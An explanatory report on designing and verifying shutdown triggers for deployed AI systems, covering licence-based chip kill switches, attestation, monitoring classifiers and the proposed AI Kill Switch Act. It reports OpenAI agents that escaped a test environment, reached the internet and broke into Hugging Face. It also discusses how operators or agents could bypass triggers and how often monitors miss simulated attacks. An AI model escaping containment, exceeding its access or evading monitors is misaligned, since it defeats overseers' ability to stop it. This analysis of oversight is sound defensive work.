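# Engineering verifiable shutdown triggers for deployed AI systems

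## What a shutdown trigger is and what verifying it in advance means

A shutdown trigger is a mechanism that stops an AI system when a stated condition occurs or when permission to run lapses. Engineers have long built such devices for other machines, such as the emergency-stop button on a factory line, the dead-man's control in a train cab, and the rods that halt a nuclear reactor. According to *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a paper on halting AI agents from outside, an essential feature of these devices is that the ability to halt a process belongs to its surroundings and does not depend on the process itself. An AI system that stops because it was trained to obey requests therefore has no shutdown trigger in this sense, however reliably it obeys.

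The subject became urgent in July 2026. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), OpenAI agents on a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion ended on 13 July, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to keep the ability to stop their systems. The bill was still in committee in late November.

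A regulator or foreign government that wants a shutdown trigger usually has no direct access to the machines. It has to judge before the AI system is deployed whether the trigger will work when needed, and much of its information comes from the company that would lose money in a shutdown. Verifying the trigger in advance means basing that judgement on evidence that does not depend on the company's word.

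### The parts of a trigger and the parties around it

Suppose a company rents a hall with 1,000 AI chips and uses them to run an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools over many steps. This agent writes code for clients and installs it on their servers. The company's staff hold the administrator passwords and the keys to the hall, so the company is the operator. A national regulator lets the agent run on condition that it stops if it ever connects to a computer outside an approved list. The regulator is the authorizer, whose signature permits the agent to keep running. If several bodies share that role, a quorum (a minimum number of key holders) has to sign. An independent laboratory, the verifier, has to certify the arrangement before the agent starts work, and it should not need to trust the operator to do so.

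The agent to be stopped also counts as a party, because software that can install programs on a client's server may also be able to alter its own monitoring.

The trigger in the hall has four parts:

- The condition is the event that should lead to a stop, here a connection to an unlisted computer. Some instrument has to measure it. An automated test that fires at a threshold is a tripwire.
- The decision turns the measurement into an order. A fixed rule can make it, or an officer at the regulator.
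- The means of stopping is whatever halts the work: the chips lock, the power goes off, or the agent loses the passwords it needs.
- The evidence of stopping is what lets the regulator and the laboratory confirm that the work really ended.

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, September 2026) describes a shutdown procedure that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face breach. The condition is an alert from an AI monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning and notifies staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Human responders make the decision, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. The pause is the means of stopping. Because OpenAI runs every part of this trigger, an outsider who wanted to rely on it would need some independent way to see that a pause had taken place.

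Stopping a powerful AI system also takes more than pulling a single plug because, as Axios points out, such systems run across many computers. In the rented hall, locking all 1,000 chips stops whatever is running on them, but not a copy of the agent that someone has already moved to another data centre.

The evidence has the same limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts with the easiest case, a data centre cut off from both its main and backup power. Outsiders can probably confirm this from the building's power draw and knowledge of its generators, perhaps with thermal imaging as well. If the operator unplugs only the AI chips, cameras or visiting inspectors can check the plugs. These methods are good because they depend so little on the operator's honesty. They can establish that the machines in one building have stopped, but not that the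 agent has stopped everywhere, which is harder to verify.

### Stopping on a signal and stopping on silence

OpenAI's procedure is a stop-on-signal design, in which the system runs until somebody commands it to stop. This is the natural way to build an off switch. It can act within minutes, and a broken telephone line or a lost key does not interrupt legitimate work.

It works only if the command reaches the chips. If the operator of the rented hall disconnects the network cable, the regulator's order never arrives and the chips keep running. Shielding against radio signals would block a wireless command in the same way. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) starts from the problem that nobody has a reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places that are physically shielded and have no internet connection.

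A dead-man switch stops the system unless permission to run keeps arriving. In Petrie's version, each chip keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A valid licence, which is a signed message from the authorizer, raises the allowance by a set amount. Each operation lowers it by one, and the chip halts when it reaches zero. The operator can still cut the cable, shield the hall or restart the machines, but each of these now brings the chips closer to a halt. Software can work in a similar way through a lease, a time-limited permission such as a decryption key that lapses unless the authorizer renews it.

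The proposal to build such licences into AI chips dates from January 2024, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a related scheme by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues the same month. *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware (the device's built-in control software) and, where the rules required one, an operating licence. Intel already sold similar licences, which unlocked extra functions on its processors.

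CNAS was mainly concerned with export control, where a smuggled chip would use up its last licence and become useless. The rented hall poses a somewhat different problem, because its operator holds valid licences and the trigger has to work during lawful use. The engineering is also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still lists on-chip counting of operations among the mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype.

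The dead-man design also stops the system when communication fails by accident. If a storm brings down the line between the hall and the regulator, the agent's clients lose their service although nobody has done anything wrong. Petrie's remedy is to let each licence last for some time, perhaps days, so that someone can restore the connection or carry in new licences on a storage device. But the chips can then keep running after the regulator has decided to withhold the next licence, for up to three days if each licence lasts three days.

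The example licence in an earlier paper, Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, covers 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use that up in 500,000 seconds, a little under six days. An operator who had saved unused licences could run the chip for longer, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that old licences are spent before they issue more.

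The authorizer's keys also become a target. Anyone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently, and anyone who stole them could issue licences without limit. The same machines can still use both designs. A stop signal can then act quickly while the line works, and the expiring licence limits the delay when it doesn't.

### Why the operator cannot simply forge permission

The dead-man switch is only as secure as its permission is hard to forge. A few standard security techniques make forgery difficult, and each closes a gap left by the previous one.

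A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. Computing the private key from the public key is infeasible with well-chosen algorithms and today's computers. The regulator keeps the private key and signs each licence with it. The chips need only the public key, which Petrie's 2025 design hardwires into the circuit. An operator who takes a chip apart therefore cannot extract the key needed to sign a licence.

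Rather than forge a licence, which is harder, the operator could record a genuine one and feed it to the chip again every day. To prevent this, the chip generates a nonce, a number used once, and sends it with its request. The regulator signs a licence for that nonce, and the chip accepts no other. Petrie uses 128-bit random numbers and estimates the chance that a new one matches any already licensed at about 10<sup>-25</sup>, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences.

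An operator who cannot fake the licence might try to bypass the check instead. In Petrie's 2024 design, the check is part of the chip's firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that controls its hardware and runs before ordinary programs do. Replacing the firmware with a version that lacks the check would let the chip run without a licence. Secure boot prevents this by testing whether the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature when the chip powers on. If the test fails, the chip does not start.

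The remaining problem is old firmware, because a version from before the licensing scheme has a genuine signature but no licence check. Rollback protection addresses this with a counter that can only go up and records the oldest version the chip will accept. Nvidia's product documentation for the H100, a widely used AI chip, describes both secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie warns that somebody has to raise the counter after installing the new firmware, and that somebody else should check that it went up, because a chip with rollback protection can still accept the old version if the counter wasn't raised.

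The laboratory could check 1,000 counters by hand or use attestation. In attestation, each chip reports its own state, including its firmware version, and signs the report with a private key unique to that chip. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so the laboratory can tell a real chip's report from a fake one without visiting the hall.

A trusted execution environment extends this protection to running programs. It is a part of the processor that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the machine's administrator. Cloud companies use them to process customers' data without being able to read it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using them to give regulators authentic measurements, such as the number of operations a chip has performed, without relying on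 the operator to report truthfully.

These mechanisms shift much of the trust from the operator to the manufacturer. Someone who stole the manufacturer's signing key, or an employee who misused it, could make altered firmware pass secure boot. Attestation identifies the firmware on the chip but doesn't show whether that firmware contains mistakes.

Physical access is the more serious problem. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly protected users against outsiders, whereas a licensing scheme has to guard against the users themselves. An operator who read a device's private key could load it onto another machine and sign false reports there. The operator of the rented hall has physical access to the hardware every day, and CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial versions of these technologies are not generally designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with such access.

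### Three claims, and how far a demonstration goes

Before it signs the certificate, the laboratory has to be satisfied that the trigger fires when it should, that nobody can bypass it, and that it does not fire when it should not. These requirements need different evidence, though people often treat them as the single question of whether the switch "works".

Suppose the operator invites the laboratory to a trial firing, in which staff deliberately activate the trigger by making the agent contact an unlisted computer. The alarm sounds, an officer at the regulator gives the order, all 1,000 chips halt, and the hall's power draw falls. This supports the claim that the trigger fires when it should, because the condition, decision, means and evidence have all worked together at least once.

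Even for that claim the support is partial, because the staff chose the event and everybody was waiting for it. Figures that Axios reports from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show how much the choice of event can affect the result. Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in every trial, caught 8 in every trial, and caught the other 12 only some of the time. A demonstration using one of the 8 would have looked flawless, while one using any of the 12 could have succeeded or failed. Because the attacks were specially designed for the test, these proportions are little guide to how often real misconduct would go undetected, but they do show that one success is weak evidence of a reliable alarm.

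The demonstration provides almost no evidence that the trigger can't be bypassed. The operator wants the trigger to fire during the demonstration, so one with a hidden bypass performs as well as a sound one. The claim that the trigger can't be bypassed also covers every action the operator or the agent might take later, including some that nobody has thought of yet, and no number of cooperative trials can test all of those. Supporting that claim requires examining the design and the hardware and paying capable people to attack them. Petrie would give that work to auditors and researchers with no ties to the chip manufacturers, who have their own reasons to keep costs low and avoid disturbing customers.

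Sources disagree about how strict the claim should be. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a proposal for chips with a built-in compliance processor, requires that there be no technically viable way around the check, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering, unless the attempt permanently disables the chip. Ansari considers absolute tamper-proofing the wrong standard and argues for an approach modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, using tamper-evident hardware, which shows that someone has opened it. CNAS also thought tamper evidence might suffice where inspectors can visit occasionally.

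Whether it is enough to detect tampering afterward probably depends on how quickly a bypass can cause harm. If a treaty limits training runs that last for months, inspectors who find a broken seal at their next visit may still have time to respond. An agent already running on clients' servers could do its damage well before an inspector arrives. The stronger remedy in that case is a tamper-responsive enclosure, which erases secrets or disables the chip when somebody opens it.

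Wrongful firing gets the least attention in a demonstration, because a trigger that stopped the cluster at every brief network fault would easily pass. Evidence against wrongful firing comes from long periods of ordinary operation in which the trigger doesn't fire, and from controls on who can withhold a licence. Preventing wrongful firing can also conflict with preventing bypass. Petrie's 2024 design would compare several meters of chip usage, since a tampered meter's reading is likely to differ from the others, and would penalise a failed comparison, for example by cancelling the rest of the current licence. A broken meter would also fail the comparison, and an honest operator would then lose use of the chip until a new licence arrived.

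## Writing the requirement: what must stop, how fast, and against whom

A laboratory can certify a shutdown trigger only against a written requirement. To be testable, the requirement must specify what has to stop, how completely, how quickly, and who might try to prevent it. The wording "the company must be able to shut the agent down" is so loose that no trigger could fail it. A company could comply by ending a single client's session, or by switching off the machines a month after a regulator's order.

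### What has to stop, and how completely

The narrowest useful scope for a shutdown is one session, a single run of the agent for one client. Ending one session doesn't interrupt other clients, but the same model may be misbehaving in their sessions too. Stopping the whole model ends all its sessions on the operator's machines. Stopping the cluster halts every chip in it, which is easier to confirm from outside but interrupts any unrelated work on those chips.

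The widest scope is every copy of the model, wherever it runs, and a switch alone can't stop them all. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists what governments would need to track and control the hardware: records of past and future chip shipments, chips whose location can be verified, a small number of registered data centres that hold most of the computing power, and repeated inspections of those sites. Without measures like these, nobody can test whether a requirement covering every copy has been met, because the places where copies could be running aren't all known.

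The operator also has to be able to tell what the requirement covers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so it suspended access for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the 12 June order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

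The requirement should be equally precise about how fully the system must stop. Throttling slows the system, for example by cutting its computing power. Suspension halts it but keeps its work in memory so that it can resume. Shutdown ends the process, and a careful requirement would also forbid a restart without new authorization. A throttling requirement needs a specific limit, such as 10 requests a minute, so that it can be tested. Even at that rate, a throttled agent could finish a harmful task of 600 requests in an hour. The lesser measures exist because a full shutdown can itself cause harm, for instance if a hospital depends on the agent.

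### How long the system can keep running

The time limit should count from the moment the problem begins, since that is when harm can start. The longest the system can then keep running is:

*detection time + decision time + delivery time + permission already granted*

Suppose the monitor in the rented hall takes up to 30 minutes to detect that the agent has contacted an unlisted computer. The officer at the regulator then has 30 minutes to decide, the same time OpenAI's responders get to dismiss an alarm. The order reaches the hall in under a second. If the operator lets it through, the chips stop within about an hour of the contact.

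If the operator has cut the cable, the chips run until their licence expires. In the worst case, a new one-day licence arrived just before the officer decided to issue no more, so the chips can run for another full day and the total is 25 hours. Each unused licence the operator has saved adds a day, so three would keep the chips running for up to four days and an hour. Delivery takes no time here, because the regulator refuses permission by sending nothing.

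The licence length can also be calculated from the maximum acceptable delay. A regulator that can tolerate only four hours, and needs one of them for detection and decision, has to use three-hour licences and prevent anyone from stockpiling them. The 1,000 chips would then need 8,000 renewals a day instead of 1,000, and a network fault lasting longer than three hours would stop legitimate work.

Short licences help much less when detection is slow. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face intrusion six days after it ended. If detection takes that long, the total delay with one-day licences is about a week, and switching to one-hour licences would save only 23 hours. The true detection time may have been longer. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed on the congressman's website, puts the time the models roamed the internet unchecked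 at four days. If those days all came before the intrusion ended, detection took about ten days.

The total time has a maximum only if each part does. An officer who is asleep might not respond until morning, so the requirement needs a default, such as treating 30 minutes without an answer as an order to stop. Detection time is harder to limit because a monitor can miss an event. The requirement can at least set a pass mark, such as an alarm within 30 minutes in 95 of 100 test cases, but the 25 hours then apply only to the problems the monitor catches.

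### Who may try to prevent the stop

Because the same trigger can take one hour with one operator and 25 with another, the requirement has to name the adversary. CNAS uses that word for anyone trying to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to evade a regulation. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, while Ansari separates commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states. For someone writing a requirement, four levels are probably enough:

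- **A careless operator** wants the trigger to work but ignores alarms or lets the approved list go out of date. A stop signal and regular practice may be sufficient here. The measurements can come from counters already on the chip, which on Nvidia's H100 track operations, memory use and power. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined attacker, since they were designed for debugging and firmware can reach them, but suitable for domestic rules where providers cooperate.
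- **An evasive company** will cut cables, save licences and edit its own logs, but will not risk opening the chips. The requirement now has to include the licence period in the time limit, and the operator's logs no longer count as evidence.
- **A covert project with a billion dollars** can hire chip specialists and equip a laboratory, but it has to stay secret. Tamper-evident hardware threatens that secrecy. The detection time for a broken seal is then the gap between inspections, so with a visit every 90 days a bypassed chip could run for 90 days before anybody knew. Inspectors also have to count the chips, because the project may be using some that it never declared.
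- **A state with physical possession of the chips** can expel the inspectors and ignore fines. A broken seal achieves little against it, so the chip has to disable itself. Petrie puts thousands of independent security blocks on each chip with this kind of sophisticated physical attack in mind. Since no chip can resist every attack forever, the requirement is better written as a cost: bypassing one chip should cost more than buying another, and should not make the next one cheaper to bypass.

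The agent can be an adversary at any of these levels. A careless operator may be running a very capable agent, so the requirement should list the agent's passwords and tools separately from the operator's.

The hardware for the fourth level is years away. Ansari, drawing on the CNAS work, estimates that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. If chip companies began in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. No one can yet meet a requirement that today's chips withstand a state adversary.

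A second-level requirement for the rented hall might read as follows. When the agent contacts a computer outside the approved list, all its sessions in the hall must stop within one hour if the operator cooperates. If the operator blocks every message from the regulator, all 1,000 chips must halt within 25 hours. Both limits must hold against the agent and against an operator who has the administrator passwords and the keys to the hall but does not open the chips. A laboratory could reject a trigger for missing any of these points.

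### The AI Kill Switch Act as a requirement

The most developed attempt to put such a requirement into US law is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency, power over the largest AI companies.

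A company must comply if it meets two thresholds. The AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must offer it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. As drafted, the thresholds exclude a company that keeps its most powerful model for internal use, and a newcomer whose model earned nothing last year. They also cover some companies that build products on other developers' models. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, calls this broader than the state laws passed so far, though few companies would meet the revenue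 test.

Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce output
- cut off users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The bill does not define "shut down", so it is unclear whether copies on a customer's own servers count. Throttling is also missing from the list, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as something developers would have to be able to do. The bill would only require DHS to consider mandating throttling, along with other graded measures such as disabling one capability or moving a service to an older version of the model. DHS would also have to consider the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

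DHS could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended conduct by an AI system qualifies if it causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction also qualifies, as does an AI system's concealment of its capabilities or actions from a monitor. The last category is loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that nobody intended, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Several of these could happen before anybody was hurt, but DHS would still have to wait for an incident. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill on oversight of the most advanced models, would let the Commerce Secretary act earlier. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities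 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes orders under that bill that could restrict development, deployment or internal use when these pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency points out that the company would carry out the order on its own servers, so the government would not hold a shutdown button. This makes the bill a stop-on-signal design in which the signal is a legal document and the operator is part of the shutdown mechanism. The order is backed by fines, which reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. At the maximum rate, 25 days of defiance would cost a company that earned the minimum $500 million a full year of that revenue. This would probably deter an evasive company of that size, but it would matter less to a much larger one.

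The bill sets a numerical limit for only one part of the stopping-time sum. It sets no limit for detection. Once a company knows of an incident, it has 15 days to report it, and DHS then has no deadline for its decision. After an order, the company must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users and confirm that it has complied "as soon as practicable". The 15 days for reporting is already much longer than the 25 hours in the rented hall. DHS might hear of the incident sooner from a victim, and the company might stop the system without waiting for an order, but the bill does not guarantee either.

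The bill also would not require anyone to prove in advance that the shutdown works, only that companies maintain the capability. DHS must publish shutdown standards within 180 days, but following them is voluntary. Mandatory verification, by audit, operating data, on-site inspection or forensic review, begins only after DHS has issued an order and the company has confirmed that it obeyed. DHS could perhaps require a test in its annual rules, or use its subpoena and investigation powers to check earlier, but it would not have to, so the first full check of a trigger could come during the emergency it was built for. A company could also escape liability for a technical defect, including one in the shutdown mechanism, by correcting it within 30 days of discovery.

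Incidents must also occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a security test, so Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The wording may still let DHS use the power, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents on another company's servers have left that environment. But the bill does not limit "other structured testing" to controlled environments, and the agents were still working on their assigned test.

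The other case that the sponsors' press release cites involves Anthropic's models. Roll Call reports that the government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The bill's list of covered incidents does not include the discovery of a weakness. As introduced, the bill would not clearly have allowed DHS to issue an order in response to either event the sponsors cite.

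The bill is still before the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast. After that date, a member would have to reintroduce it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) lists a duty to keep a kill switch among several proposals for AI legislation and reports no clear consensus on which could become law.

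### The argument over the bill

The sponsors' case rests largely on the June episode with Anthropic's models. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues that the government had to improvise with an export law that had no risk thresholds and offered no option between doing nothing and causing a worldwide outage. Lieu adds that regulators can already recall dangerous food, toys and cars, and cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring AI companies to keep a shutdown capability. The June episode is good evidence that a graded legal power would be useful. The poll shows that people want a working switch, but it is little help in judging whether this bill would produce one.

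Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, makes the opposing case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and the bill's lack of deadlines supports that doubt. Another objection is that a legal minimum could become "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet and then stop improving on. This is a real risk if a law requires a capability without testing it, since a company could cite a switch that had never worked under attack. Measured time limits and independent tests would reduce this risk, although companies might still stop at whatever the tests measured.

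Thierer also worries about abuse, because a power to switch off an information technology could become a power over speech. According to *Reason*, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly for this reason. The bill gives companies some protection by letting them ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the request to DHS does not suspend the order, and a court may take far longer to rule than a business can stay closed. The competitive objection, that Chinese developers would face no such duty, would apply in part to any national law. Lieu also accepts in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

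Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. Those dates fit badly with the criticism in *Reason* that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. Cost is a more practical concern. Bhargava expects opposition because the capability is expensive to build and existing systems may lack it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the scheme would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Relying on the operator to carry out a shutdown order may be acceptable when the operator is careless, but it gives almost no assurance against a covert project or a hostile state.

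### Stop duties in Europe and California

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people assigned to oversee a "high-risk" system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The law identifies high-risk systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, rather than by their computing cost. The overseers usually work for the organisation using the system, so they are much closer to the problem than DHS would be when issuing an order.

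The phrase "safe state" also covers something the American bill omits. An AI system that controls a chemical plant could cause an accident by stopping halfway through an operation, so a requirement has to describe the condition everything else is left in after the stop. Article 14 sets no time limit and specifies no adversary. The Act does require an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, which is closer to advance proof than anything in H.R. 9917, but for most of the listed uses the provider carries out that assessment itself.

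California came closer to independent proof with Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million and exceeded a computing threshold, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping both training and use of the model and every modified version under the developer's control, but not copies outside its control. The developer would also have needed a written protocol describing the conditions under which it would shut a model down. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to shut down a customer's resources, so someone other than the developer could have stopped a model running on them.

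Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The bill did not define "promptly" or specify an adversary that the shutdown had to withstand, so an auditor would have had to decide what counted as passing.

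## Choosing the condition that fires the trigger

California's vetoed bill would have left each developer to specify the conditions for shutting down its model. The choice of condition largely determines what a verifier can confirm. A laboratory can check in an afternoon that a chip stops on a given date, but testing cannot prove that a program recognises every dangerous act. The conditions that are easiest to check are also the worst indicators of whether the agent is doing harm.

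### From a date to a judgement

The simplest condition is an expiry date. For example, permission runs out at midnight on Friday, and the system stops unless the authorizer has renewed it. The verifier has to confirm that the device keeps accurate time and that the operator can't set the clock back. *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) study of chips with built-in compliance checks includes accurate timekeeping among its design requirements for this reason. An expiry date takes no account of behaviour, so a dangerous agent can run until the date passes, and a harmless one stops if its permission isn't renewed.

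A count of operations, as in the licences described earlier, is slightly harder to check because the verifier has to examine the meter as well as the rule, but it gives some idea of scale. Suppose serving clients uses about half the capacity of the rented hall's 1,000 chips, and the regulator sets a monthly allowance at that level. If the operator also trained a large new model, the allowance would run out before the end of the month. But the count may not distinguish harmful work from ordinary work, because an agent that deletes a client's records may use as many operations as one that writes the client's billing software.

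A meter outside the chip can take a physical measurement such as power draw, and the chip's own software cannot alter the reading, but the reading can be hard to interpret. Something is running if the hall is supposed to be idle and draws as much power as on a busy day. But if ten of the 1,000 chips are doing forbidden work while the rest serve clients, the total changes by about 1%, which ordinary variation in demand would hide.

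A forbidden network connection is better evidence of behaviour, since an agent usually needs a network to harm outsiders. The rule is simple, because a destination is either on the approved list or not. Petrie and Aarne see promise in checking destinations in the network interface controller, the component that passes a chip's data to other machines, because the check then doesn't depend on the inner workings of the AI chip. The verifier still has to confirm that data can't leave the hall by another route, including through the approved destinations. This last check is easy to get wrong. In its technical report on the July break-in, OpenAI concedes that cutting direct internet access was insufficient, because its agents could reach shared services that had internet access.

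The hardest condition to check is a classifier's judgement that behaviour is dangerous. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories. This one scores a record of the agent's activity, and the trigger fires when the score passes a threshold. A good classifier might catch an agent that deletes records on a client's server when the server is on the approved list, which none of the other four conditions would catch. The verifier can confirm that the installed classifier is the one it tested and that every session passes through it, but it can only estimate the classifier's accuracy from samples of behaviour that someone thought to include.

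Decoys fall between a connection rule and a classifier. OpenAI's technical report lists "deception-based tripwires" among its planned additions. A typical example in computer security is a fake password that no legitimate task would require, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. The laboratory can test the alarm by using the password, and false alarms should be rare. However, the decoy catches only an agent that finds it and tries to use it.

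A trigger can combine several conditions. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a chip's licence only if auditors have received evidence that the chip's recent use followed the rules. An expiring licence, which is easy to check, then enforces a condition that is much harder to check. The trigger can also fire when the classifier's reports stop arriving, which protects against the monitor crashing or someone switching it off. Neither arrangement helps when a working classifier labels a dangerous session as safe.

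### OpenAI's monitoring after July 2026

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a trigger that depends on classifiers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out the stages:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. They run at every token, which is a word or part of a word.
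2. When a classifier registers a possible problem, the case goes to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each level. They examine the agent's use of tools, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system brings concerning activity to light. A likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
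4. The paged teams then have the 30 minutes described earlier to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

A pause should therefore follow within about an hour of the monitor detecting the activity, but any delay before detection adds to that time. The 30-minute figures are only a goal and an expectation. Nothing in the published design forces a pause if staff miss the deadline, although OpenAI's technical report describes work on a system that would terminate evaluations when nobody answers a page.

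OpenAI requires this monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, so in the rented hall, about 167 of the 1,000 chips would be used to monitor the other 833.

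An operator would have a financial reason to monitor less of the work. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that, for their own hardware checks, a cost increase of 1–2% is tolerable in typical cases, 5% if regulation demands it, and 20% only with high-level support. The verifier should therefore confirm that the monitor still covers all the work after certification, when the operator may be looking for savings.

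People still make the final decision in this design, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In September the company told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

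OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own retrospective estimate. During the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve how well its monitor detects the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the estimate partly measures how well the monitor detects an incident it has already been adapted to, and it might give less warning of a new kind of incident.

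A page would also have helped only if its recipients had understood it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, but the leaders handling it did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. The company later rebuilt the affected service and resumed the evaluations. The new rule might have changed the outcome, because staff would have had to prove the alarm false before letting the work continue.

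OpenAI already had monitoring of its agents' reasoning in July, but didn't run it on the evaluations that led to the break-in. It is much easier for a verifier to find a gap in a monitor's coverage than to find that a classifier is inaccurate. The laboratory can compare a list of everything running on the chips with a list of what the monitor receives.

### How much monitors miss

The ten-trial test of Anthropic's monitoring, described earlier, gives some idea of accuracy. Axios reports the company's overall figure as 50% of malicious behaviour caught, which matches the share of attacks caught at least once in ten trials. A deployed monitor may get only one chance. With 8 of the 40 attacks caught every time and 12 only sometimes, the average detection rate in a single trial was between:

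*(8 × 10 + 12 × 1) / 400 = 23%* and *(8 × 10 + 12 × 9) / 400 = 47%*

The test appeared in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic based that rating partly on monitoring and partly on its belief that the model had no dangerous coherent goals. A detection rate below 50% would be weak support for a regulator who wanted the trigger to work even if that belief was wrong. The response to an alarm was correspondingly mild. Axios describes a system that can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people, with less emphasis on automatic shutdown.

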